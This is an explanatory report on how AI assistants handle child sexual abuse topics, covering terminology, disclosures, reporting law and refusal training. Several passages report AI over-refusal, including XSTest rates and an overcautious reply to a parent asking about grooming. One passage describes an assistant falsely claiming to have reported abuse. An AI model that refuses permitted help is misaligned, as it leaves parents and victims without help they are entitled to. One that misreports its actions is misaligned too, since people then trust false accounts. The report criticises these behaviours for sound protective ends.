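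The research also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler co-led the current WHO guidance and co-wrote all three meta-analyses described here. Scotti Requena and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote several of the studies they reviewed. Independent replication would be valuable, though this overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

For journalists, a rule is worth following even on this evidence, because a news story loses very little by leaving out a method. An AI developer can also apply a rule more consistently than the newspaper industry can, since it doesn't have to persuade thousands of editors. But the developer has to check that the model follows the rule and doesn't react to it by refusing to discuss the subject.

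### Words for abuse

A working group of 18 organizations developed the main guidance on the language of child sexual abuse and adopted it in Luxembourg in 2016. Greijer and Doek (2025) wrote the second edition, *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation*, with contributions from victims and survivors. More than 40 organizations took part in the revision, according to ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children.

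Many of the recommendations are meant to avoid words that suggest a child consented. ECPAT's *Overview Terminology Guidelines 2025* (2025) advises against "child pornography" because the material is itself a form of abuse. It also rejects "transactional sex" for anything involving children, since the phrase could make exploitation seem legitimate. The guidelines rest on specialists' reasoned judgment rather than on trials like those of recovery stories. Such trials would be hard to run because the harm the guidelines describe is a gradual change in how people think about children.

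An assistant can follow this advice without correcting its users. If the partner in the earlier example writes that she has found "child porn" on her husband's laptop, correcting her would delay the help she needs. The assistant can use "sexual images of children" in its reply. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation uses that phrase in its public messages, and it is easier for a frightened person to understand than "CSAM".

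Guidance for journalists also covers the word "pedophile". The child-protection organization ICMEC Australia, in *Words Matter* (2023), its one-page summary of the first edition, recommends "child sex offender" for someone who has committed a crime, because pedophilia is a specific psychological condition. Newspapers called the Belgian murderer Marc Dutroux a pedophile, although a psychological assessment found that he was not sexually attracted to children. Stelzmann, Jahnke and Kuhle use his case to show how reporting confuses attraction with abuse in *Media Coverage of Pedophilia and Its Impact on Help-Seeking Persons with Pedophilia* (2022). They found recommendations for reporting on child sexual abuse, but no comprehensive ones for reporting on pedophilia.

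### What German patients said about the news

To study how such reporting affects people who seek treatment, Stelzmann and colleagues held four group discussions in spring 2018 with 20 patients at the Berlin site of the Dunkelfeld network. All had a diagnosed disorder involving attraction to children. Their own therapists led the discussions, which each lasted about 90 minutes.

The patients thought that most coverage treated pedophilia and child abuse as the same thing, though they had noticed some improvement. Many said they lost confidence or became more anxious when a major abuse case was in the news. Some put off telling anyone about their attraction. One said that if he saw three reports in the week he planned to confide in someone, he might wait another week or a month.

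Many patients had decided to come for treatment after reading factual reports about the programme, especially interviews with people already in it. A few had delayed because media coverage had led them to expect the other group members to be "monsters", though they didn't see themselves that way.

Reports about abuse and its legal consequences also discouraged some patients from offending. One said that fear of discovery had reduced his use of CSAM, at least for a time. Guidance that omitted every mention of the law to spare people's feelings could therefore remove a useful deterrent.

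The patients wanted journalists to distinguish attraction from abuse, mention that help exists, and show people who live with the attraction without offending. One objected to interviews that show the speaker in a hood with a distorted voice, because they made him think of monsters too.

The study is useful for identifying which messages matter to patients, but not for measuring how much they matter. All the participants had reached treatment, so the study leaves out people whom the coverage permanently deterred from seeking it. Patients may also have been reluctant to criticize the programme in front of their therapists, and two of the three researchers worked at the hospital that runs it. Up to 90% of patients at the site had offended before treatment, mostly by using CSAM, so their request for more positive stories does not mean that they had all lived without harming children.

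### How prevention charities speak to help-seekers

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation based the four points in its warnings (the crime, the harm, the consequences and the help available) on research with arrested offenders. Smith reports that an independent evaluation of its first campaign using these points, in 2015, found 25% more calls to Stop It Now and five times as many visits to the website. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the wording rather than the advertising.

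The charity's phrase "help to stop" suits a man who is viewing CSAM, but the troubled adult, who says he has never offended, could hear it as an accusation. "Help to stay in control" or "help with these thoughts" would suit him better, so an assistant shouldn't use the same wording in every reply.

Alexandra Roth, a social worker interviewed in Psychotherapy Networker's *The Client No One Wants to Treat* (2024), starts from a goal she shares with her clients. She tells them that she is there to help and that they want to avoid breaking the law or hurting anyone, then asks how they can make the rest of their lives good enough to be worth protecting. This treats clients as able to choose while making clear that abuse hurts people. Roth has seen only ten such clients, none of whom had offended as far as she knows, so her approach draws on clinical experience and is not a tested method.

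### Five working rules

These sources suggest five rules for an assistant that discusses child sexual abuse. None of the rules has been through a Delphi process or a trial in AI conversations.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Tested or expert opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the attraction from the act | Terminology guidance; German patients | Expert opinion, supported by patients' accounts |
| State plainly that abuse harms children | Prevention charities; terminology guidance | Expert opinion; charities have tested it only within longer warnings |
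| Say that help exists and behaviour can be controlled | Stories of recovery from suicidal crises; German patients; therapeutic warnings | Partly tested: stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts, and offers of help deterred some visitors to a fake pornography site |
| Name a service | WHO; prevention charities | Partly tested: calls rose after a campaign, but without a comparison group |
| Leave out method | WHO | Tested for suicide in observational studies; expert opinion for child abuse |

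The rule on control needs careful wording. An assistant can truthfully say that the attraction doesn't make abuse inevitable, but it can't promise that a particular man will stay in control. For someone who has already offended, the rule also removes an excuse, because he is responsible for behaviour he can control.

The rule against describing methods has to be looser for child abuse than for suicide. A newspaper can leave out how someone died without making the article less useful, but a parent needs a description of grooming. For child abuse, the rule therefore covers only instructions that someone could use to commit it.

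Following WHO's advice about myths, an assistant might also rephrase the first rule. It could say "Many people with this attraction never abuse a child" instead of "Not all pedophiles are child abusers", which states the same fact but repeats the link it is meant to correct. No study in these sources has compared the two sentences, though such an experiment would be inexpensive.

To turn these rules into proper guidance, researchers could copy Paton's separate panels, with one each for survivors, child-protection professionals and people in treatment. If every rule needed strong support from each panel, survivors could block language they found insulting even if they were outnumbered. The panels would probably agree quickly that answers should name a helpline, but they would find it much harder to agree on what to call the people who ring it.

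### The dispute over "minor-attracted person"

The American advocacy organization B4U-ACT campaigns for people to say "minor-attracted person", or MAP, instead of "pedophile". It also puts people with this attraction in touch with therapists. Supporters of the term argue that "pedophile" has come to mean "child abuser", and that someone who expects to be treated as an abuser will not ask for help. Stelzmann and colleagues cite a survey in which 14% of German and 28% of American respondents agreed that people with pedophilia who had never offended would be better off dead. In B4U-ACT's 2011 survey of nearly 200 people attracted to minors, almost half had seriously considered suicide because of the attraction.

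Some researchers prefer the term because it also covers attraction to older children and teenagers. Lievesley and colleagues used it in the title of their survey of health workers.

Critics say the term normalizes abuse. It sounds like the name of an ordinary sexual orientation, and "minor" is a bland legal word that makes it easy to forget that the person is a child. One of the German patients compared pedophilia to homosexuality. Such comparisons worry critics because children, unlike adults, can't consent to sex. Supporters can reply that the term describes only an attraction, and that B4U-ACT's therapists aren't asking anyone to accept abuse.

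However, soft language for the attraction can carry over into descriptions of abuse. Psychotherapy Networker describes one of B4U-ACT's founders as having been jailed for "having a relationship with a teenage boy". The word "relationship" suggests consent, which the terminology guidelines try to keep out of such descriptions. Jackie Craissati, a forensic psychologist interviewed for the same article, says that even clients who seek help play down what they have done. She has gritted her teeth while clients called a child flirtatious. An assistant that adopts all of a user's vocabulary could repeat such claims.

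There is little evidence to settle the dispute over labels. In *Pedophile, Child Lover, or Minor-Attracted Person?*, Jahnke, Blagden and Hill (2022) studied what 286 people attracted to children thought of different labels. These preferences matter if the aim is to get people to talk, but they can't show whether a label makes someone more likely to seek treatment or makes the public more tolerant of abuse.

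An assistant can avoid most of the problem by using a description, such as "people who are sexually attracted to children". It is longer than either label, but it doesn't call anyone an offender and it keeps the word "children". If a user calls himself a MAP, the assistant can refer to "your attraction to children" without adopting the label or arguing about it.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

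In February 2024, social media commentator Frank McCormick shared a screenshot in which he asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether it was wrong for adults to be attracted to minors. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Gemini replied that the question was "multifaceted" and needed more than a yes or no. The chatbot referred to "minor-attracted person status", said that attractions are not actions, and warned that calling everyone with pedophilia evil was inaccurate and harmful.

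The newspaper called this an apologist stance. Fabio Motoki, a lecturer at the University of East Anglia, suggested that such replies could reflect a progressive bias introduced by the people Google hired or the instructions it gave them. Neither point shows that Gemini's reply was inaccurate, since people do not choose this attraction and it does not always lead to abuse.

Gemini's reply followed the first of the five rules but, at least in the parts the newspaper quoted, neglected the second. It warned about prejudice against adults with the attraction without saying that abuse harms children. It also treated the whole subject as too complicated for a direct answer, although the answer to whether an adult may act on the attraction is simply no. A survivor who read the screenshot could reasonably conclude that the chatbot cared more about the adults' reputation than about what had happened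 to her. Applying WHO's rule against both sensationalizing and normalizing suicide would have revealed the problem, since Gemini avoided sensationalizing its subject so carefully that it came close to normalizing it.

A better reply could keep all the accurate information and still be shorter:

> "Sexual contact with a child is always wrong, and it can cause lasting harm. People don't choose to be attracted to children, and many with this attraction never abuse a child, but every adult is responsible for what they do. Anyone worried about their own thoughts can get confidential help from a service such as Stop It Now."

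The condemnation comes first here because McCormick asked a moral question. The troubled adult asked where to find help, so the answer to him should begin with the service. He has already said he never wants to act on the attraction, and an assistant can agree with him in half a sentence: "You're right that acting on it would hurt a child, and there are people who can help you make sure you never do."

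## What happens after someone discloses abuse or a risk of it?

A user who tells an AI assistant about child abuse may have suffered it, know of it, fear committing it or have committed it. The company that runs the assistant may review and report what the user writes, but the assistant's reply may be the only response the user gets. The assistant should therefore not promise that the conversation will stay secret or that someone will step in to help.

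### Four kinds of disclosure

| Who is speaking | What they need first | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A child who is being abused, or an adult who was | Someone who believes them and tells them it was not their fault | Sending a child to her parents before knowing who is hurting her |
| Someone who knows of abuse | Whom to tell, and how soon | Suggesting that they question the child or confront the suspect |
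| Someone who fears offending | A confidential service, and distance from any child he is worried about | Treating the fear as a confession |
| Someone who has offended | A way to stop at once and stay away from the child | Comforting him before asking whether a child is still at risk |

These priorities are mostly common sense, and nobody has tested them in conversations with AI. They also allow for differences within each group. For example, an adult whose abuse ended 30 years ago may only want to talk, and can decide later whether to go to the police. The assistant can mention that the abuser may still have access to children, but the decision to report is hers.

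If a child is in danger now, the assistant should give the emergency number first, whichever of the four groups the person belongs to. A man who says he is alone with a child and losing control needs to get another adult there and leave the child with them before he reads about therapy. If he has just hurt a child, the child may need a doctor, and he may be the only adult who knows. A girl whose abuser is in the next room may not be able to speak on the phone, so the assistant should ask whether she can call safely and offer a text service if she can't. If the danger is next weekend rather than tonight, there is time to involve a teacher or child protection services.

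### Children who don't ask for help

Many abused children never clearly say so. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, cite research showing that children often reveal abuse a little at a time, attribute it to a friend, or say it and take it back. They describe a chatbot that helps a girl with her homework about volcanoes after she mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes.

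Egal and Taskin blame the categories that companies and researchers use to define unsafe conversations. They examined 174 categories from 17 classifiers, benchmarks and policies, and sorted them by what each one describes.

| What the category describes | Number |
|---|---|
| What the model writes | 104 |
| What the user intends to do | 25 |
| The user's own situation | 15 |
| Too vague to classify | 30 |

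Ten of the 15 categories about the user's situation concern harm from the AI system, such as emotional dependency. None covers harm that another person is doing to the user. The child-safety benchmark KORA has a category for domestic harm and neglect, but its definition covers only what a model must not say.

The audit shows a gap in how companies and researchers test for safety. It does not show that developers give their models no guidance on the subject, because it left out documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The researchers also claim to have proved that the problem has no name, which is a little too strong because the 30 vague categories include every category in one child-safety benchmark.

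In August 2026, Egal and Taskin also sent five invented messages to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They scored each reply from 0, for ignoring the disclosure, to 3, for asking the kind of open question that trained interviewers use with children. "What happened last night?" is an open question, whereas "Did he hit you?" suggests an answer.

None of the 30 replies scored 3. The chatbots did best when a child described abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. All six recognized the harm and refused to help hide it. When a child described violence at home and then took it back, three chatbots still treated it as serious and three accepted the retraction.

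With only thirty replies, a true success rate of up to about 10% could easily produce no successes. The researchers did not test Claude, and they tested only a lightweight version of Gemini. Their initial scores matched on 24 replies but differed on all six about the friend, so the finding that chatbots do better in such cases is less certain than the finding that they never asked an open question.

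A program that detects disclosures would not solve the problem by itself. In an invented example, 1,000 of every million conversations with children contain a real disclosure, and the program catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It would flag 900 real disclosures and 9,990 ordinary conversations, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. Sending every flag to child protection services would overwhelm them, and Egal and Taskin note that the burden would fall hardest on families that these services already treat worst. Alerting a parent could be dangerous if the parent is the abuser. Monitoring children's messages also conflicts with laws that protect their privacy.

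But an assistant doesn't need to be nearly as sure to ask a question as to make a report. If it asks the girl with the sore arm what happened, and she fell off her bike, she has lost a few seconds.

### Guidance from helplines and the industry

In July 2026, Child Helpline International, a global network of helplines for children, published *Guidelines on Children's Use of AI for Seeking Help and Emotional Support* in separate versions for helpline staff, children, and parents. The staff version warns that children may stay silent about AI-generated sexual images of themselves because they are ashamed or don't see the images as abuse. Some staff may not recognize the images as "real" abuse either. The guidelines tell helplines to treat these cases with the same care and urgency as any other case involving child sexual abuse material. An AI assistant should do the same for a boy who writes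 that "it's only a fake picture, but everyone at school has it."

The children's version suggests ways to start a difficult conversation, such as telling a parent that something online "made me feel weird". An assistant could offer similar words to a child who wants to tell someone but doesn't know how to begin. The version for parents recommends teaching children in advance how to report an upsetting reply, which adults they can trust and how to reach a helpline, so that they already know where else to go if the assistant fails.

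Child Helpline International does not want AI to replace human contact. Its *Supporting children and young people in an AI enabled world* argues that children still need empathy and trusted relationships that technology can't reproduce. But a child may tell a chatbot first, so the chatbot has to make it easy for the child to reach a person next.

More specific guidance may be coming. The Tech Coalition produced the guidance on disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned, according to Newsroom America. It doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers people who fear offending, or only victims and witnesses. Publishing it would let survivors' groups and clinicians criticize it, and would carry little risk, since advice on supporting someone who discloses abuse wouldn't help an offender.

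### Who may read the conversation

OpenAI uses classifiers to check how people use its services. In 2025, it said that its experts review possible abuse only after a classifier has flagged it, and that only trained members of the responsible teams can see the information. It also compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material.

The accuracy of these programs affects how many innocent users have strangers looking at their files. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI, in an evaluation of its new image classifier, estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones. If both estimates are right, most of the images it no longer flags are not abusive.

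People outside the company can also see information from a conversation. OpenAI now takes part in Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation on their platforms. OpenAI is also offering police child-safety units a tool for searching long chat logs and the records that companies hand over under legal orders. If police obtain a user's records, an investigator could therefore later find a conversation that no classifier flagged.

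Uploading an image is especially risky, even for someone trying to protect children. OpenAI said in 2025 that it bans anyone who tries to upload or generate CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). If the partner who found images on her husband's laptop uploads one to ask whether it is illegal, she could lose her account and be reported. An assistant should tell her early on not to upload, copy or forward the images, to leave the laptop as it is, and to contact the police.

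OpenAI's treatment of written requests is less clear. In 2025, it said that it reported requests for CSAM as well as uploads, and banned the accounts immediately. Under the ChatGPT warnings it announced in November 2026, even repeated violations may not lead to a report. The warnings may apply only to searches, with uploads and attempts to generate CSAM still reported without a warning, but users can't be sure.

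### What US law requires

The main federal law, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, requires online providers to report apparent CSAM offences to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible once they actually know of them. In 2024, Congress added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to the offences they must report. Providers may also report an offence that someone seems to be planning, but they don't have to. The law does not require them to search for any of these offences.

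These duties fit disclosures badly. If a girl writes that her uncle is abusing her, and no images, trafficking or online enticement are involved, the company has no duty under this section to report it. A man who says he is attracted to children and has never acted on it has not described a crime. It is unclear whether the company must report someone who confesses to viewing CSAM but uploads nothing. The law covers facts that point to an apparent offence, which could include a confession, but Congress wrote it with images on a provider's own service in mind. It is also debatable whether a company "knows" about a message that only its model has processed.

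NCMEC passes reports to the police. OpenAI says that when it finds evidence of ongoing abuse, it investigates further and sends NCMEC additional reports for priority handling.

### When companies go to the police directly

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the figure appeared in a post about violence, in which OpenAI also promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the referrals, according to *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (IT之家, 2026) mentions the number right after describing OpenAI's practice of alerting police to imminent threats of violence. The count probably leaves out most child abuse cases, which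 go to NCMEC, so it can't be used to estimate how likely someone seeking help is to be reported.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The measure seems aimed at people who might commit violent attacks, but an automated system could mistake a man seeking help who keeps returning to his fear of abusing a child for one of them.

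Teenagers also can't be sure whether a parent will hear about a conversation. Constantin reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Alerts on other subjects seem unreliable. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents and received no alerts, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The published findings on alerts do not cover disclosures of abuse. An assistant should not tell a teenager that their parents will or won't hear about the conversation.

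### How a therapist's duties differ

Law and professional rules set a therapist's duty of confidentiality and its limits, whereas an AI company's promises of confidentiality come mainly from its own policies, which it can change.

| Who hears the disclosure | An admitted past offence | A child at risk now |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist in Germany | Must normally keep it secret | May inform the youth welfare office |
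| Therapist in the US | Must usually report suspected abuse of someone who is still a child; states differ on other cases | Must usually report |
| Therapist in Canada | Must report if it gives reason to suspect that a child needs protection | Must report, even if no abuse has happened yet |
| OpenAI | Reports uploads of CSAM and attempts to generate it; no clear public rule on written confessions | May refer imminent threats of violence to police |

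These summaries are simplified, and a patient should ask about the local rules. California, for example, widened its reporting law in 2014 to cover patients who admit viewing CSAM online, and therapists have fought the change in court. Attraction alone does not normally require a report in any of the three countries, though some professionals in the British survey described earlier said they would report it anyway.

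A patient can ask a therapist, "What would you have to report?" before disclosing anything sensitive, and a good therapist can answer precisely. An assistant usually can't give a precise answer to the same question, because it doesn't control the company's classifiers or know what its reviewers will decide.

### What an assistant can truthfully say about confidentiality

An assistant should never say "this stays between us" or "nobody will see this". It would also be wrong to tell someone who has described only an attraction that the police are on their way. For ChatGPT, a truthful answer could be:

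> "I can't promise that this chat is confidential. The company that runs me checks chats for some kinds of content, its staff may review what its systems flag, and it reports some things to the authorities. I can help you find a confidential service without you telling me any details."

The last sentence may matter most to a man who is afraid, because he can get a helpline's number without confessing to anything and then ask the helpline about its rules. Even an anonymous service may have to act if a caller gives details that identify both himself and a child in danger.

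The timing is harder, because a warning about privacy in the first line might end the conversation. If he asks only where to find help, the assistant can name the service first and then add a sentence about privacy. But it should explain the limits of privacy before it asks what he has done, because he can't take back his answer. If it needs to know whether a child is safe, it can ask without requesting an account of past offences.

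False reassurance can hurt victims too. If an assistant tells a girl "I've reported this" when it can't, she may wait for help that isn't coming. It should tell her plainly that it can't send help, then help her decide whom to tell today.

### Does reporting protect children or silence people?

The case for reporting is that it can stop abuse that no conversation would stop. A report may lead police to a child nobody else knows is in danger, or to the children shown in a collection of abuse images. Speed also matters, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* argues that aligning laws, company practices and AI safeguards would let investigators act on reports faster. A child's claim to protection from ongoing abuse is much stronger than the abuser's claim to privacy.

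The case against reporting every disclosure is that people who expect a report may say nothing, and then neither the police nor a therapist can do anything. The two arguments can be compared with a simple model. Let t be the chance that a conversation, and any treatment that follows, prevents later abuse. Let r be the extra chance that a report prevents it, and s the share of people who would stay silent if they knew the company reported such disclosures. Reporting prevents more abuse when:

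(1 − s)(t + r) > t

This is the same as r > t × s ÷ (1 − s).

| Share who would stay silent | Reporting prevents more abuse only if r is more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 times t |
| 50% | t |
| 80% | 4 times t |

The model leaves out justice for children who have already been abused, which is a reason to report even when no future abuse is likely. It also assumes that reporting someone doesn't make their treatment less effective.

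Nobody has measured s for AI assistants. Many people on forums for those attracted to children say that fear of exposure keeps them from seeking help, which suggests s could be high. But Canada's Talking for Change receives referrals despite mandatory reporting, so s is clearly below 100% there. Confidentiality also has risks, since a few men in the 2015 Dunkelfeld study continued to abuse children during confidential treatment.

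A company could keep s low by saying little about what it reports, since people won't fear a rule they don't know about. But it would then be getting confessions from people who wrongly believe they are speaking in confidence, and the approach would stop working once the first cases reached the news.

It makes more sense to treat the disclosures differently. For the troubled adult, who describes no offence and no particular child, r is close to zero, so a report would achieve almost nothing and could frighten away others like him. When someone describes ongoing abuse of a child whom the police could find, r is high, and the company should report it even if some people then stay silent. The hardest case is someone who has used CSAM in the past but shows no sign of having a child in his life. The viewing harms the children in the images, and he may have committed other offences, but treatment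 might help him stop.

Companies could make this choice fairer by publishing, in words a frightened person can understand, which written disclosures they report. A man who has never offended would then know he can ask for help, and someone who is abusing a child would know that a confession to a chatbot won't stay secret.

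## What does a good answer contain?

A good answer gives people what they asked for in a form they can use, with any warning they need to act safely. In studies of chatbots' answers about abuse, the main problem was often that an answer was too long to use or left out an important warning, and seldom that the chatbot refused to answer.

### How good have the answers been?

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Prosser and Edwards, 2024) tested six models on 100 prompts about online safety and grooming, running each prompt ten times on each model. Some prompts asked for general safety advice. Others included or described part of a real chat between an offender and an adult posing as a child, and asked whether it showed grooming or what the child should do. All six models gave fairly good general advice but were much less reliable about the chats. Some found grooming in one run and denied it in the next,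 and some invented details, such as the child's name. Prosser and Edwards concluded that no model was clearly suitable for preventing grooming. The six included ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which are long out of date, so the scores no longer matter. Repeating each prompt is still useful, because one good answer doesn't show that a model is reliable.

A later study found that the information was better but not much easier to use. *Artificial intelligence chatbots as sources for patient education material on child abuse* (2025) compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot with those the National Child Traumatic Stress Network, an American organization, publishes to common questions. Child psychiatrists and a pediatric psychologist scored all four sources on eight of the network's questions. The chatbots' information was about as good as the network's, but their answers were significantly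 longer. All four sources scored poorly on actionability, or how clearly a text tells readers what to do, with an average of 64%. The text also required a tenth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 15-year-old, which is too high for many of the children who might ask.

The most detailed study is about adults whose partners or former partners use technology to spy on or harass them. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, had experts rate 268 answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots (Ruth and Aimee) built for survivors of partner abuse. The models tried to answer every question, but 86% of the answers were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. The specialized chatbots did no better than the general ones.

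Many of the flaws were missing warnings. The experts recorded 88 cases in which an answer did not warn the user against alerting the abuser before collecting evidence, and 80 in which it did not say that a sudden change could make him more dangerous. The researchers had told the general models to put the user's safety first, but that instruction alone did not prevent these omissions.

Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 survivors to rate answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice, but being overwhelmed came up 71 times in the comments. One reply from Ruth was 692 words long. The survivors did not rate the answers that experts considered flawless any higher than the others, though there were only 22 such answers. People may not notice that a warning is missing, so user satisfaction is a poor test of safety.

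Current models would probably do better, and the 86% includes answers with only minor gaps. But the missing warnings matter for the partner in the earlier example, because she also shares a home, and perhaps devices, with the person she has reason to fear.

### Training a model to do more than refuse

OpenAI's safe-completion training has two stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains that the model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. In the second stage, other models score each reply for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and the training rewards the product:

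reward = h × s

A reply therefore scores low if it is useless or dangerous. The scores below are invented examples for replies to the moderator who wants a policy on messages that sexualize children.

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A paragraph on the gravity of child abuse | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| A policy with realistic sample messages | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
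| A policy that describes types of message | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |

Helpfulness can be direct, which means doing the task, or indirect, which means explaining a refusal well or offering a relevant alternative, and a reply can score highly for either. Crediting indirect help is useful when the model has to refuse, but it could also reward deflection. For example, a kind reply that gives the worried parent only a hotline number might score well if the scoring model overrates indirect help.

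To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, mostly without knowing OpenAI's rules, compared the models' replies to 2,000 real prompts. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. The prompts concerned illicit behaviour in general, and the paper gives no separate results for child safety, so the gain there could be larger or smaller.

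Under one of the rules behind the training, the model should politely refuse a user who expresses a clear intent to do harm, even if the information requested is harmless. A model could misapply this rule to someone who says "I'm afraid I might hurt a child", mistaking a fear for an intention, and turn away a person who is trying to prevent abuse.

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how a model refuses requests. Their system prompt for Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, covers suicide, drugs, violence, weapons and sexual crimes. It tells the model to decline warmly, suggest a step the person can take, name a suitable service and end with some hope. They tested it on 500 prompts, with another AI model as the judge.

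| Measure | Generic prompt | PsychoSafe prompt | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that refused | 90.6% | 96.0% | 6.1% |
| Replies that referred the user to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 46.8% |
| Use of a psychological method (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 34.8% |
| Relevance to the user's message (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 15.9% |
| Overall score (0 to 100) | 71.9 | 92.0 | 28.1% |

The improvement is large, but refusing counts towards the overall score, so the test can't show whether the model refuses too much. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the over-refusal rate rose from 12.4% with the generic prompt to 24.0% with the PsychoSafe prompt. A company that added this prompt to a general assistant might give better refusals to people who should be refused, but also refuse more worried parents.

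Barmina and colleagues also trained the model on PsychoSafe replies so that it would not need the prompt. It then referred nearly everyone to outside help, but its replies became less relevant. It sometimes treated a victim or witness as the offender, which would be a terrible reply to the partner. These problems arose partly because the training examples paired thousands of prompts with only 14 handwritten responses. Just 326 of the 8,019 examples in the full dataset concerned sexual crimes.

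The training also transferred poorly to other subjects. Without a system prompt, the trained model refused 17% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 59% for the original model, though it also refused fewer safe ones. Barmina and colleagues recommend PsychoSafe for specialized services, such as crisis platforms. They did not test whether a better-worded refusal leads anyone to seek help.

### What a better refusal adds

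An assistant should refuse some requests about child abuse, but a good refusal gives the person another way to get help. Li and colleagues sorted the refusals in their study by the reason the model gave. In about 70%, the model gave a moral or legal reason. In 23% it gave no reason, in 6% it cited its own rules, and in 1% it claimed to be unable to do the task. They also separated refusals that only offered other help (55%) from those that provided it (39%).

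Suppose the moderator asks for realistic sample messages to train her reviewers. These invented replies all refuse:

| Type of refusal | Example |
|---|---|
| No reason | "I can't help with that." |
| The model's rules | "My guidelines don't allow me to write those messages." |
| Moral judgement | "Sexualizing children is wrong, and I won't take part in it." |
| A reason and an offer | "I won't write sample messages, because someone could send them to a child. I can help in other ways." |
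| A reason and actual help | "I won't write sample messages, because someone could send them to a child. Your reviewers can use these four severity levels instead." (The levels follow.) |

The last reply is the most useful because it lets the moderator continue her work. It also explains which part of the request caused the problem, without suggesting that she wants to abuse anyone. Li and colleagues cite research in which users found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than informative ones, but in their own study they did not ask users for their opinions.

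Models were least likely to give actual help when they refused requests about sexual and violent harm. Some of those requests leave little to help with, but an assistant can still tell a person who asks for CSAM where to get help to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 refused one such request and gave the number of Stop It Now for people struggling with attraction to children. Li and colleagues worry that replies like this imply that the user is ill or morally deficient, and may provoke him. Their concern about tone is fair, but the experiments with therapeutic warnings described earlier suggest that offering help can deter people. The assistant can say "If you want help to stop, this service is confidential" without diagnosing anyone.

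Researchers are also looking for ways to add this help without weakening the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's decision to refuse but steers the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### The parent and the moderator

The sample answers below are illustrations, and nobody has tested them. The parent asked what warning signs of grooming to look for at her daughter's sports club. A good answer could be:

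> "Warning signs include an adult ignoring the club's rules about being alone with children, messaging your daughter privately or asking her to keep secrets. These signs don't prove abuse, but you should raise them with the person responsible for child protection at the club. I'd ask now who that is and how coaches are allowed to contact children. I'd also tell your daughter that she can always talk to you about a secret, even if an adult told her not to, and that she won't be in trouble."

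This answer gives the parent things to notice and something to do about each. An overcautious assistant would say it can't discuss grooming and give her a hotline number. A careless one might tell her not to worry because the club checks its staff, or describe grooming as a plan from the offender's point of view.

If a parent then writes that a coach has asked her daughter to keep their messages secret, the assistant should switch from general advice to advice about her daughter. It should tell the parent to keep the messages, stop any contact between the coach and her daughter, and report him to the club and to either the police or child protection services without confronting him first.

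A parent might also ask how offenders hide abuse. The assistant can answer by explaining what parents should check. It should stop helping if the user wants to secretly gain a child's trust or keep her parents from finding out.

The moderator needs a draft she can edit. It should include:

- A definition of sexualized content about children that covers text, images, fiction and AI-generated material.
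- Severity levels, from sexual comments about a child up to signs that someone is abusing a child now, with an action and a deadline for each.
- Exceptions for news, education and survivors' accounts, so that reviewers don't remove posts by the people the policy should protect.
- Instructions for preserving evidence and reporting it to the authorities, without making extra copies of illegal images.
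- Limits on how long reviewers work with this material, and support for those it distresses.

Lecturing the moderator would be an over-refusal. It would be careless to give her sample messages that an offender could send or a list of phrases that reviewers usually miss. She may really need such a list, but she can get one from a child-protection organization that checks who receives it. If she asks for wording that would get past her reviewers, the assistant should decline and offer to help her write the request to that organization.

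### The partner who found images

The partner needs short instructions in the right order:

> "I'm sorry, that must be a terrible shock. Don't copy, send or upload the images, and leave the laptop as it is. Call the police, if possible from a phone your husband can't check, and don't tell him what you've found before you speak to them. If there are children at home, don't leave him alone with them. Are you and any children safe right now?"

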